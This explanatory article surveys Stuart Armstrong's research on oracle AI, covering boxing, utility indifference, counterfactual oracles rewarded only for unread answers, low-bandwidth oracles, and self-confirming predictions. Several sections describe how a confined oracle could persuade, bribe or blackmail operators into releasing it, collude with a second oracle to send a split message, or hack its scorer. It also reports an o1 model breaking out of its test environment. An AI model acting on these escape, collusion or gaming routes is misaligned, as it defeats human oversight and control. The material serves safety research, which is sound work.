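# Stuart Armstrong's work on oracle AI and counterfactual oracles

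## Oracle AI and the 2012 survey of ways to control it

An oracle AI, or oracle, is an artificial intelligence that can act on the world only by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name. Some people worry that a machine far more intelligent than themselves might pursue goals its makers never intended. They have repeatedly proposed oracles because an oracle seems to offer much of the benefit of such a machine while avoiding much of the danger. An oracle can design a drug and leave people to decide whether to make it, whereas an AI that trades on a market or runs a laboratory acts before anyone can check what it is doing. The proposal usually includes boxing, which means confining the AI physically and digitally so that its answers are its only channel to the world.

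Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, analysed oracle AI with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2012. In 2017, he and Xavier O'Rourke proposed two designs: a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, and a low-bandwidth oracle, which is limited to a short list of answers.

Boxing deliberately leaves the oracle a way to communicate. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly boxed AI still affects the world through what it tells people. A sufficiently able oracle might pretend to be benevolent, bribe or blackmail its operators, or give advice that eventually leads to its release. In informal role-plays where one person plays the oracle and tries to talk a supervisor into letting it out, the person playing the oracle has succeeded surprisingly often.

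The incentive for any of this would come from the reward, a number designers give the system to measure how well it has done. The system picks the output that it expects to earn the most reward. An episode is one run of the oracle, from question to reward. An oracle that counts only the current episode's reward gains nothing from a scheme that would raise its reward ten questions later. This rules out some of the worst plans, but not all of them, because a reward for accuracy can also encourage the oracle to influence events within a single episode.

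Suppose a forecaster everyone trusts announces that a certain company will fail within the year. Banks call in their loans, suppliers ask for cash, the best staff leave, and the company fails. It might well have survived if the forecaster had kept quiet, but the forecast still counts as correct. This is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true at least partly because somebody announced it. Milder cases are common. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) mentions forecasts of inflation, which change how consumers behave, and forecasts of crime, which change where the police go.

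### Capability control

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012, *Minds and Machines*) surveys possible ways to control an oracle. It sorts them into capability control, which limits what the oracle can do or know; motivational control, which shapes its goals; and checks and balances.

Physical boxing is the simplest kind of capability control. The three authors recommend it in every case but consider it insufficient, because physical barriers don't stop an oracle from persuading people with what it says. They therefore discuss at length the people outside the box, whose psychological weaknesses an oracle could exploit through social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up access or information.

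Another approach restricts what the oracle knows. Its builders could confine it to a virtual world, so that it never learns about the real one. The authors single out naive reliance on this method as dangerous. The builders would have to avoid leaving clues to the virtual world's origin, and then get useful answers about the real world from a system that is supposed to know nothing about it.

Two other restrictions in the paper matter more for later work. One is to limit the output. An oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" has far less room to persuade than one that writes essays, but it is also far less informative. The other, which the paper credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, is to reset the system after each answer. An oracle that remembers its conversations can learn which of its operators is lonely or in debt, and can spread a manipulation over many replies that each look harmless.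 Wiping its memory removes this knowledge. The reset works best if the oracle's goal also covers only the current answer, because otherwise it still has a reason to leave something useful behind for its later runs.

### Motivational control and utility indifference

A box restrains an AI whose goals may conflict with staying inside it. Motivational control would remove that conflict by giving the oracle goals that do not lead it to leave. One might try to program it to do nothing except answer questions, but that instruction does not settle how far the oracle may go to answer well. More computing power and more data would improve its answers, so an oracle that valued correct answers above everything might see the rest of the planet as raw material for both.

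Restrictions in space and time would make the oracle care only about what happens inside a certain region and before a certain date, so that remote consequences carried no weight in its choices. Nobody could yet write the code for this in 2012, but Armstrong and his colleagues thought that a few good ideas might make the concepts precise enough to code rigorously.

The most developed method in this family is Armstrong's own. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would add a step to its plan and seize the explosives, the detonator or the guard before defecting. If it valued being destroyed exactly as highly as defecting successfully, it would skip that step, because a plan with fewer steps has fewer ways to fail. Its designers could try to set the two values equal by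 hand, but they would need to know how much the AI valued defection, and if they knew that, they would simply set that value to zero.

Armstrong's construction avoids the need to know. The designers tie the detonator to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, which comes out 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. An outcome of 1 sets off the charge with very high probability. Let u be the AI's utility function, the rule that gives every possible world a value. Now take all the worlds that share one history up to the measurement and call that group E. It splits into E₁, where the result is 1, and E₀, where the result is 0. Write U(E₁) and U(E₀) for the average utility in each part, weighted by probability. The new utility function v agrees with u everywhere except in E₁, where

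v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The average of v over E₁ is then U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), the same as its average over E₀. Both results of the measurement therefore have the same expected value to the AI, so its decisions before the measurement do not depend on p. It decides as it would if p were zero and the charge were never going to go off.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 0.99. Defecting at once is worth 10 to the AI if the charge doesn't explode and 0 if it does. Disarming the charge first takes effort and risk that reduce the value by 1, so that plan is worth 9 either way. Under u, immediate defection has an expected value of 0.1, so the AI disarms the charge. Under v, the correction raises the value of the explosion to 10, so immediate defection is worth 10 and the AI chooses it, even though the explosion will almost certainly destroy it. The AI still has accurate beliefs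 about the explosives, but it has no reason to disarm them.

In the report, Armstrong describes several ways the method could go wrong. If the AI worked out beforehand that the result 0 was impossible, it would have to compute an average over worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero. He therefore prefers a quantum measurement to human ignorance as the source of chance. People cannot sort all possible worlds into the required groups, and letting the AI do the sorting is risky. But the correction also holds for coarse groups, so humans with a rough version of the utility function could at least check that the two sides still balance. Armstrong thinks an AI that rewrites itself would normally keep the indifference, but another agent might threaten to destroy every AI built this way, or the AI might raise the value of defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes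 place.

*Thinking inside the box* considers making an oracle indifferent to whether anybody reads its answer. By the arithmetic above, such an oracle would write its answer as if nobody would read it, and so would have no reason to try to persuade a reader. The 2017 counterfactual oracle produces the same behaviour more simply, through the reward, while the low-bandwidth oracle uses the limit on output. Both designs depend on an oracle whose goal covers only one answer at a time, as in Ord's reset.

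Armstrong and his co-authors thought that motivational control as a whole was potentially promising, but that nobody could use it before understanding AI motivation much better.

### Checks and balances, accuracy and the choice of questions

Checks and balances, an idea borrowed from human institutions, could involve several AIs watching one another, or answering the same question separately so that people could compare the results. Such arrangements work among humans partly because no official is vastly cleverer than all the others. Oracles that can predict one another's replies might do better by giving the same false answer than by exposing it, and the people the arrangement should protect would be its weakest party. The paper describes the methods beyond physical confinement, including checks and balances, as "variously insufficient, problematic, or even dangerous".

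An oracle must be accurate as well as contained. One that stays in its box but gives wrong answers is useless, or harmful if people act on them, so the 2012 paper also reviews ways of measuring accuracy. A simple method is to compare the oracle's forecasts with events and reward it for being right, but this fails when a forecast changes the event it predicts.

Hudson uses a hospital example to show how badly this can go. An intensive care unit gives extra care to every patient whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, that chance is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. If the system predicts 90, the patients get the care, their risk falls to 20, and the prediction is 70 points off. If it predicts 20, they go without, their risk stays at 90, and the prediction is again 70 points off. The most accurate option is to predict exactly 70,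 which is just low enough for the patients to go without extra care. Their risk is then 90, and the prediction is only 20 points off. A system trained purely to be accurate would therefore settle on a prediction that leads to the most deaths, without any ill will towards the patients.

Sometimes any of several answers would prove correct. If a highly trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise, people buy and prices rise, but a predicted fall would also come true because people would sell. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes observe that accuracy gives the oracle no basis for choosing between the two predictions. They add that asking it to pick the outcome that is better for humanity brings back the problem of giving an AI the right values, which using an oracle was supposed to avoid.

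The choice of question is also a safety measure, and *Thinking inside the box* discusses which questions may be safe to ask as well as methods of control. Asking about the fate of a currency may be riskier than asking whether a mathematical proof is valid, because the currency's fate may depend on who hears the answer. Vague requests are risky because the oracle has to fill in whatever the person leaves unstated. Someone who asks how to end a disease, for example, leaves out many conditions about cost, side effects and the survival of the patients.

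### A discouraging exercise with a hopeful comparison

In the paper's conclusion, the authors called their review of the proposed solutions a "generally discouraging exercise" and the control problem "genuinely hard". They partly blamed neglect. Control methods in other fields had received long theoretical study or practical refinement, but those for oracle AI had received almost none, so the authors thought a little effort might bring a lot of progress. They also considered the negative results useful because they guard against false confidence.

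They also argued that keeping an oracle accurate and contained is "strictly simpler than the general AI safety problem", because a boxed AI leaves its keepers with more tools. Limits on its body and knowledge mostly depend on the box, and many ways of shaping its motives work better inside one. They concluded that there were grounds for steering research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) maintained that oracles are "not particularly safe", since people remain open to traps and social engineering or may come to depend on them, but that they are still "strictly safer" than general AIs.

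The comparison is convincing, but only while the AI stays confined. Developers can usually take the same precautions with a confined AI as with an unconfined one, and confinement is an additional safeguard. However, people might want to release the oracle, as might the oracle itself.

### The pressure to let the oracle act

Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, objects that work on confinement assumes an AI's builders want to keep it confined. A cautious group may succeed completely and still gain little if another group later frees its own AI deliberately. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists profit or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, and ethical or philosophical conviction as reasons someone would do this. An owner might even put the AI in charge of a large corporation, in which case it would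 not need to trick anybody.

Gwern strengthens the economic side of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An AI that acts for itself can decide which data to gather and when to consult a database or run other software, which makes it both more intelligent and more useful. Firms that rely on tools that only answer questions would then lose to firms that use agents, so a world of question-answering AIs would be unstable even if they all worked as designed.

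This does not refute the technical claim of 2012, because an oracle can be easier to make safe whether or not anyone wants to buy one. It is a bigger problem for the recommendation to steer research towards oracles, which depends on people choosing to keep using them. The paper's conclusion lists technical obstacles but does not discuss that choice. Defenders of oracle research reply that nobody sensible expects many organisations to hold oracles safely for years, and that the useful question is what one careful group could achieve in the few months when it had the only one. Their position is coherent, but this is a much narrower kind of success than the published papers describe, and a reader of the 2012 conclusion could easily think that a secure box would be enough.

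*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, reports that commercial laboratories are working to make their systems agentic (able to pursue tasks on their own initiative) because users want it and it makes business sense. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

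## The counterfactual oracle, rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

Armstrong and O'Rorke posted the first version of their paper, *Good and safe uses of AI oracles*, in November 2017 and revised it in June 2018. A 2016 draft had described three designs instead of two. The paper pessimistically assumes that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would persuade its reader to release the oracle, which could then collect unlimited reward. In *Oracle paper*, the post announcing the work, Armstrong compared the task to a problem in cryptography, where Alice has to get answers from her oracle without letting key information reach an eavesdropper, Eve.

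The counterfactual oracle has no reason to look for the answer that frees it, because it earns nothing from an answer that somebody reads.

### One episode, with and without erasure

Suppose a user asks what a certain share will cost in a week. The oracle writes its answer where nobody can see it yet. A random device then triggers an erasure event with a small probability, say one in a hundred.

Usually no erasure occurs. The user reads the answer and can trade on it, and the oracle gets zero reward whatever it wrote. If an erasure occurs, the user sees a blank screen and the answer goes to an automatic scorer. A week later, the scorer compares the answer with the real price and issues the reward, and the episode ends.

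One reader of the announcement suspected that an oracle could give the dangerous answer to every question until somebody eventually read it and let the oracle out. Armstrong replied that when the user is going to read an answer, the episode ends before she does so, and the oracle's reward doesn't cover anything that happens afterward. The reader objected that this assumes a well-behaved AI. Armstrong answered that the designers supply the reward, so they can define it to cover one episode and train the oracle the same way.

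### Why the best answer is the unread one

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o).

E is the erasure event, and I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. F is the fact the question asks about, here the share price, and o is the oracle's output. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score for reporting one's true expectation, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. Hiding the answer meets this condition by preventing readers from reacting to the forecast and changing the outcome.

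Write ε for the probability of an erasure and 𝔼 for an expected value. The expected reward for giving the answer o is

𝔼(R | o) = ε · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E) + (1 − ε) · 0.

The second term is zero for every answer, so the effects of people reading the answer cannot make one choice better than another. In the first term, nobody has read o, so the price does not depend on o. The factor ε is the same for all answers. The oracle therefore does best by choosing the o with the highest expected score in the world where its answer stays hidden.

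With the quadratic score, S(F, o) = −(F − o)², this can be worked out exactly. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

𝔼((F − o)² | E) = Var(F | E) + (𝔼(F | E) − o)².

The variance, Var(F | E), measures how uncertain the price is when nobody reads the answer, and the oracle can't change it. The other part reaches its minimum of zero when o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected price if nobody reads the answer.

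An invented example shows how this differs from an ordinary oracle. If nobody reads the forecast, a share will cost either 40 or 60, with equal probability. If people read a forecast of 0, they panic and the price falls to 0. An oracle scored on published forecasts would choose 0, because that forecast comes true exactly. The counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its forecast, so a forecast of 0 would have an average squared error of 2,600. A forecast of 50 would have an average squared error of 100, so the oracle chooses 50. A message that would persuade the user to open the box also scores badly, because it is scored only as an estimate of the share price, and it is a bad estimate.

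The derivation also requires that the oracle cannot influence the random device. Under the quadratic score, the reward after an erasure is at most zero, so an oracle that could tamper with the device would gain by preventing erasures.

### Which questions it can answer

A machine has to do the scoring, because a person who read the answer could be manipulated by it. This limits the oracle to questions whose answers a machine can check, such as questions about prices or election results. A request for a plan to end a war does not qualify, since no machine can look up the right plan. The result must also be known before the episode ends, which makes forecasts about the distant future impractical.

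Users must also accept the blank screen without asking again. Someone who still wants to know the price may put the question to a second oracle and trade on its answer. Then, even when the first oracle's answer is erased, the price it has to predict depends on the second oracle's answer. If the two oracles are alike, self-confirming predictions are possible again. Rubi and Johannes expect this to happen in practice, because operators who want every answer will repeat or rephrase their questions.

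A reader suggested that the oracle could assume all its future answers will stay hidden too. Armstrong replied that after n questions the oracle would then be describing a world with probability εⁿ, in which the user had probably begun to behave strangely out of frustration. If ε is one in a hundred, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million. He preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid repeat questions.

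### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the reward on a small neural network with 128 hidden units, which had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the profits ran from 0 for the first company to 25 for the last. If people did read it, the company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 with its prediction unread therefore made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6.

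During training, the network's error fell to zero on unread answers but not on read ones, as expected from the derivation. The remaining error can be calculated from the formula, although this calculation is not taken from the paper. If the network predicts the unread profit p exactly, the published profit is 1.3p and the squared error is (0.3p)², which averages about 19.1 over the 26 companies.

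By the same arithmetic, a company that would earn a profit of 6 if nobody read the prediction would earn 10.5 if people read a prediction of 10.5, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. An oracle that learned from published results would gradually move towards predicting 10.5.

The experiment shows that the training signal leads a simple network to the intended answer. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because the companies respond to predictions according to a fixed formula and there is no reader to persuade. Armstrong's 2019 simulation of four oracle designs gave the oracles more ways to fail.

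The gap between 6 and 7.8 is also a problem for the user, who wanted to know what the company would earn and got a figure that stopped being right when people read it. The mathematician Heitzig (2026) generalizes this objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. Anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "assuming I never learn this answer" is false, so if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the forecast describes a situation the reader is not in. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events and tries to remove the oracle's choice among self-confirming forecasts. The oracle reports a set of values instead of a single number, and a fixed mathematical rule picks the smallest set that stays correct however a reader narrows it down. In simple cases this set is the range from the outcome when readers have no information to the value reached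 by repeatedly announcing a forecast and correcting it. For the company above, the range would be 6 to 10.5 if raising either end of an announced range never lowers the profit.

Heitzig's objection is strongest when a forecast greatly changes events. A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is still useful when reading it changes events little, or when the user can estimate the effect and correct for it.

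### Learning from rare erasures

Michaël Trazzi raised a practical difficulty. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if ε is one in a hundred, it answers about a hundred questions for each one it learns from. Early on it would try answers more or less at random, and Trazzi worried that it might hit on an escape message while people were reading. The reply was that a random string is extremely unlikely to be such a message and that the reward doesn't push the oracle towards one. That argument is less reassuring for a system that has already learned to write persuasively from human text.

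Trazzi also thought that the zero rewards could mislead the oracle, because most answers in its record would have a reward of zero regardless of their accuracy. The quadratic score makes this worse because its highest possible value is zero. An answer that people read therefore gets the same reward as a perfect one, and a higher reward than a scored answer that was slightly off. The effect averages out with enough data, but ε may be too small for that. Trazzi agreed that skipping the learning step whenever there is no erasure would solve the problem.

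He was still unimpressed. He argued that if learning from live questions is so slow, designers will train the system in a sandbox and then freeze it, which is not a new idea.

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains what the design adds to supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that come with correct answers. The counterfactual oracle also learns this way, with the later price as the correct answer, but it keeps learning while people use it, and chance decides which live questions become training examples. When an erasure occurs, the current question becomes a training example.

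Paul Christiano had described the same arrangement as "counterfactual oversight", mainly for systems that predict what a human overseer would tell them to do. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* contrasts it with the usual routine of collecting data, training a system and then deploying it. The world changes after the data are collected, and the data may contain accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Under counterfactual oversight, the training examples are chosen after the system has answered. If the system can't predict that choice, it can't tell training questions from ordinary ones, so good behaviour on training questions must carry over to ordinary ones, which isn't guaranteed for a system that stops learning before it is deployed. Christiano thought the full procedure would usually be overkill, but valued it as a robust solution for extreme cases.

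Dai nevertheless said it was wrong or misleading for the paper to call its designs "both safe and useful". For instance, a hostile agent might one day control the reward signal, and an oracle that predicted this could shape its answers to suit that agent. An oracle that can only approximate human behaviour might also imitate a human-like agent whose values are not human.

### Can the scorer withstand the oracle?

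During an erasure, the oracle has something to gain from affecting the world, but nobody reads its output, and the design assumes it has no way to affect anything. Alex Turner doubted this in a comment on Dai's post, since the scorer is a physical machine and the oracle's output is a physical input to it. He argued that making the machine very hard to hack would have the same weakness as boxing, because the builders would still be running a system that is looking for ways to hurt them.

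Dai replied that the scorer could be extremely simple. It would hold the answer in a memory buffer and measure how far it was from a figure obtained independently. Attacking such a scorer seems much harder than manipulating a person. Christiano added that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its error, would not steer the network towards such an attack. He thought the danger belonged to inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a trained system pursues the goal its training was meant to instil.

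Dai became less confident as he worked through what this would require. One trained system might try to make its answer close to the true figure, while another tried to make the scorer report a small error. They behave identically as long as neither hacks anything, so the designers can't tell them apart by their scores. Even the first system, the better of the two, could reduce its error by changing the true figure if it found a way out of the box. The designers need a system that tries to be accurate but acts as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and was unsure whether training could reliably produce one.

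In the same discussion, commenters questioned the assumption that the oracle will care about only one episode. One of them, Ofer, imagined a training method that scrambles the network whenever it fails and leaves it alone whenever it succeeds. After a very long run, the surviving network would probably be one that arranges for its own future success, even though each training step depends on a single episode. Christiano answered that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on maximizing reward within the episode, and Ofer accepted that the example did not apply to gradient descent. Evan Hubinger thought that a system with longer-term goals could still emerge, because caring about the future may be simpler than caring only about the episode as the trainers define it.

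Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of its prediction when choosing it. They argue that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one exactly to the extent that it is consequence-blind. A person who says whether Harry Potter would beat Superman is describing an imaginary world, but may pick the answer that impresses their friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world where nobody reads its answer, but choose that answer for its effects in the real world. Training on hidden answers rewards accurate predictions but does not guarantee that the oracle ignores their effects when choosing them. Rubi and Johannes say that nobody currently knows how to make consequence-blindness more likely.

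These objections don't invalidate the derivation, which shows which answer earns the most reward if the scorer is secure and the oracle cares only about that reward. Whether training would produce such an oracle is a separate question, and nobody in the exchanges I consulted claimed to have settled it.

### Influence diagrams, blank screens and sequence prediction

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind restated the design as a diagram in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019). The diagram shows a system's decision, its reward and the relevant parts of the world as points, with arrows from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if, after links carrying useless information are removed, a path of arrows leads from that part to the system's reward. For an ordinary oracle, arrows run from the answer to the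 state of the world and from there to the reward, so the oracle has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do so.

The counterfactual oracle can be described with two causal diagrams, one for when people read its answer and one for when only the scorer receives it. When people read the answer, the reward is fixed at zero, so the oracle has no incentive to manipulate them. When only the scorer receives it, the oracle still has that incentive, but there is no arrow from the answer to the world, so it can't act on it. The diagrams make this logic easy to check, but only for the arrows somebody has drawn. Turner's objection amounts to adding an arrow from the answer to the scoring machine. The method also assumes a perfectly rational system that reasons only about what its decision causes.

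*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the counterfactual oracle in a single diagram with two copies of the world, one actual and one counterfactual. People read the answer only in the actual copy, and the reward depends only on the counterfactual copy.

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that needs no real erasures. The oracle learns a model of the real world and then plans in an edited version where people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would best predict events there and shows that answer to its real users. But it must predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having observed it. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's design, the real erasures supply those observations, and Holtman compares them to exploration, which means occasionally trying an action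 to learn from it. As a substitute, he suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer gave them as little information about the present question as a blank screen would.

Armstrong found that the reward was unnecessary. Christiano had asked whether a simple sequence predictor, a system that guesses the next item in a series of observations, would work instead. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answers that it would. When an erasure happens, the predictor receives a special message saying so. Users get a counterfactual prediction by asking for its best guess about the next observation, assuming this message has arrived. They can also ask without that assumption, and the difference between the two predictions indicates how far the forecast could manipulate events. For the company whose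 profit would be 6 if nobody read the forecast, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5.

### Links to Scientist AI

The recent work closest to the counterfactual oracle is Scientist AI, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's programme to build systems that predict and explain without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the programme, cites Armstrong and O'Rorke among earlier work on AI that only answers questions. It also warns of the problem they addressed, that even a purely predictive AI might in effect choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to deliver. According to Heitzig, other papers from the programme propose asking only counterfactual questions, the simplest being how likely an event is if the answer is deleted.

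In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) name a different inspiration, the "counter-factual disconnection" in a 2017 paper on AI containment by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy. Their training method also differs from Armstrong's. Their predictor learns from a fixed set of data, with no feedback from its deployed answers or their consequences, whereas a counterfactual oracle keeps learning from live questions and hides the answers it learns from. They prove that, under assumptions about the training process and the rarity of dangerous predictors, such training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through many coordinated errors.

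## The low-bandwidth oracle, limited to a short list of answers

The counterfactual oracle avoids manipulation by describing a world in which nobody reads its answer. The second 2017 design, the low-bandwidth oracle, instead earns its reward in the real world, where the user reads its answer and acts on it, so it may have a reason to influence her. To limit this risk, the user draws up a short list L of answers that she judges safe, and the oracle must pick one. Armstrong first called this the on-policy oracle because its predictions concern the world it expects to see.

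The 2012 survey had already discussed oracles that can only answer "yes" or "no". The 2017 paper bases the limit on the list's length on the shortest message that would persuade the user to open the box. If that message takes k bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer, the number of answers, |L|, must be far below 2ᵏ, because a choice among |L| answers conveys log₂|L| bits. If k were 20, a list of a million answers would convey almost enough bits for the dangerous message, while a list of 32 would convey only five.

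Nobody knows k, which could be very small if the box has a flaw that a few characters can exploit, or very large if the oracle must persuade a large group of sceptics who each have a veto. A careful user therefore has to guess low, and may have a much shorter list than she would like.

### Rewarding a choice from the list

Suppose the user lists some companies and asks whose shares will do best over the year. At the end of the year she ranks them. If r(o) is the rank of the company the oracle chose, its reward is

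R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for choosing the best performer, 0.75 for the second, 0.5 for the third, 0.25 for the fourth and nothing for the last. A user who cares mainly about finding the winner could set the reward to 1/r(o) instead, where r(o) is the chosen company's rank. If one company is certain to come second and another is equally likely to come first or last, the safe choice has the higher expected reward under the first formula, 0.75 to 0.5, but the risky choice has the higher expected reward under the second, 0.6 to 0.5.

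The user doesn't have to write a formula for the oracle's reward. A counterfactual oracle needs a machine to score its hidden answers, but here the user can read the answer, watch what happens and decide how much reward it deserves. A sufficiently able oracle could work out what she is likely to reward, so she can ask for things she would recognise but cannot define.

The reward must be episodic, because an oracle that also valued rewards from later episodes could spread a long message across many answers. A choice among five companies conveys about 2.3 bits, so 431 answers could carry a 1,000-bit argument, and each would look like an ordinary share tip.

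### Questions whose answer survives being announced

The low-bandwidth oracle can still make self-confirming predictions. In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) accepts this but argues that the harm is limited because the oracle has only a few predictions to choose from. The user can reduce the harm further by choosing the right questions.

Write φ for the case in which the oracle gives no answer. The answer that would then do best is

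o* = argmax 𝔼(R(o) | φ),

where argmax picks the entry in L with the highest expected reward. The question is top-answer-preserving if the same entry also wins when each answer is judged by what would happen if the oracle gave it:

o* = argmax 𝔼(R(o) | o).

The question "Which of these five towns will have the most rain next month?" qualifies because the rain doesn't depend on the answer. A question can also qualify if the answer has some effect on the outcome, as long as the effect is too small to change which answer is correct.

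The fictional companies in the paper's second experiment show how a question can fail the test. Half of them gain 10 in profit when the oracle names them, and the other half lose 10. Suppose the leader is one of the losers, and the runner-up, one point behind, is one of the gainers. Naming the leader would leave it nine points behind the runner-up, while naming the runner-up would put that company nine points ahead. An oracle that has learned how the companies react will name the runner-up, and its answer will be correct, but only because naming the company raised its profit.

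Choosing research projects is a more useful case. A user has a list of a thousand projects and wants to know which is most likely to succeed. She funds the oracle's choice and, for comparison, another project drawn at random from the list. She rewards the oracle if its choice does better, which she can judge entirely subjectively.

This arrangement gives the oracle nearly the same incentive as funding and ranking all thousand projects. A project that would rank r-th out of n beats a randomly chosen rival with probability (n − r)/(n − 1), which equals the share-picking reward. The calculation assumes that a project does equally well regardless of who recommended it. In practice, the oracle's endorsement could attract better staff, and a judge who knows which project the oracle picked might rate it more generously. Blind judging would remove the judge's bias but not the staffing advantage.

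### Two safe answers can make one dangerous message

Picking one project out of a thousand takes almost ten bits, which may be more than the user is willing to allow. Suppose her question has 1,024 possible answers, so that specifying one takes exactly ten bits, but she trusts any one oracle with only five. She could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, so each would choose from 32 options.

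Together, the two oracles can send a dangerous ten-bit message that neither could send alone, because 32 × 32 = 1,024. If the user can't check the first half until she has the second, neither oracle will have received its reward when she reads the whole message. A message that leads her to release them could then earn both oracles far more reward than an honest answer would. They may not need to communicate, since each could predict what the other will do.

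Splitting a question is safe only if the user can check and reward each part of the answer before she asks for the next. An early draft of the paper illustrates this with a hundred doors, one hiding a prize and the rest hiding traps. Asking two oracles for one digit each of the right door's number is unsafe because the user can't check one digit alone. Now suppose there are ten doors, each leading to ten more, and a sign behind the correct first door shows the user that she is on the right track. She can reward the first oracle as soon as she sees the sign, which ends its episode before anyone asks about the second door. The first oracle then gains nothing by starting a message for the second oracle to finish.

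Many questions can't be divided this way. For example, if the answer is a project's number on a list, a user can't test the first five bits of that number separately.

### Armstrong's simulation of four designs

In 2019 Armstrong compared both designs with two less careful ones in a small simulation. At each step, an oracle predicts a number x between −5 and 5, then observes an outcome y and receives a loss of (x − y)². The average outcome is 2x + 2 when x is at most −1 and x + 1 when x is between −1 and 1. For larger x, it rises to a peak at x slightly above 3 and then falls. Only two ordinary predictions, −2 and 4, come true on average.

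The outcomes also vary around their average, with a standard deviation of zero for predictions below −2.5, one for predictions from −2.5 to 1, and x for predictions above 1. Armstrong added a tiny region around 2.5 to represent cheating, where the oracle gets a loss of zero by hacking the system or tricking its user. The best honest prediction is −2.5, with a loss of 0.25.

The first oracle ignored its own influence. It started at a random number and then, for 10,000 steps, predicted the average of all the outcomes it had seen. In 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs it settled on 4, where the outcomes vary so much that the loss is 16. In the rest it fell to −5 and stayed there, with a loss of 9. Under the formula, the average outcome is always lower than the prediction when the prediction is below −2, so the oracle's predictions keep falling towards −5. About three in ten random starting points lie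 below −2. The oracle did better while it was still learning than after it had settled.

The low-bandwidth oracle could choose only from the 11 whole numbers. It spent 1,000 steps trying each in turn and the other 9,000 repeating whichever had the lowest average loss. It chose −2 in 50.3 per cent of 1,000 runs and −3 in the rest, each with an expected loss of 1. It could not give the best honest answer or the cheating one, because neither was on its list. A third oracle used the same method with 101 answers, spaced a tenth apart. It found both answers and repeated the cheating one for the remaining steps.

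For the counterfactual oracle, Armstrong erased one prediction in ten and replaced it with a zero, and the oracle learned only from those steps. It quickly settled on 1, the correct average outcome when nobody sees its prediction. The cheating answer didn't help it, because an erased answer has no effect. Publishing a prediction of 1, however, would raise the average outcome to 2.

The simulation shows how the designs work, and it also reveals a weakness of the short list. With no prediction published, the average outcome would have been 1. The low-bandwidth oracle moved it to −2 or −4, so it still steered events a long way without cheating. The simulation can't show how well a short list protects anyone in practice, because Armstrong built the curve by hand and put the cheating answer between two whole numbers. Had he put it at 3, the oracle with 11 answers would have found it too. Judging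 the protection would require knowing how often real lists contain such an answer and whether a trained system would look for it.

### Scoring predictions that people read

Machine learning researchers now study forecasts that change what they forecast, a topic they call performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that carries out an act, such as making a promise. Much of this research looks for models that predict well in the conditions their use creates. For an oracle whose answers people read, another question is whether any scoring rule would make it report its actual prediction.

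Usually none does, according to Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a prediction a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecaster has announced it. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI announces a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability becomes

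f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points.

Under the quadratic score, the AI does best by announcing that a run is certain, even though that forecast is inaccurate. The actual probability of a run then rises to 94.6 per cent, and the expected squared error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent and 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 60 per cent. The announcement also makes a run as likely as any forecast can.

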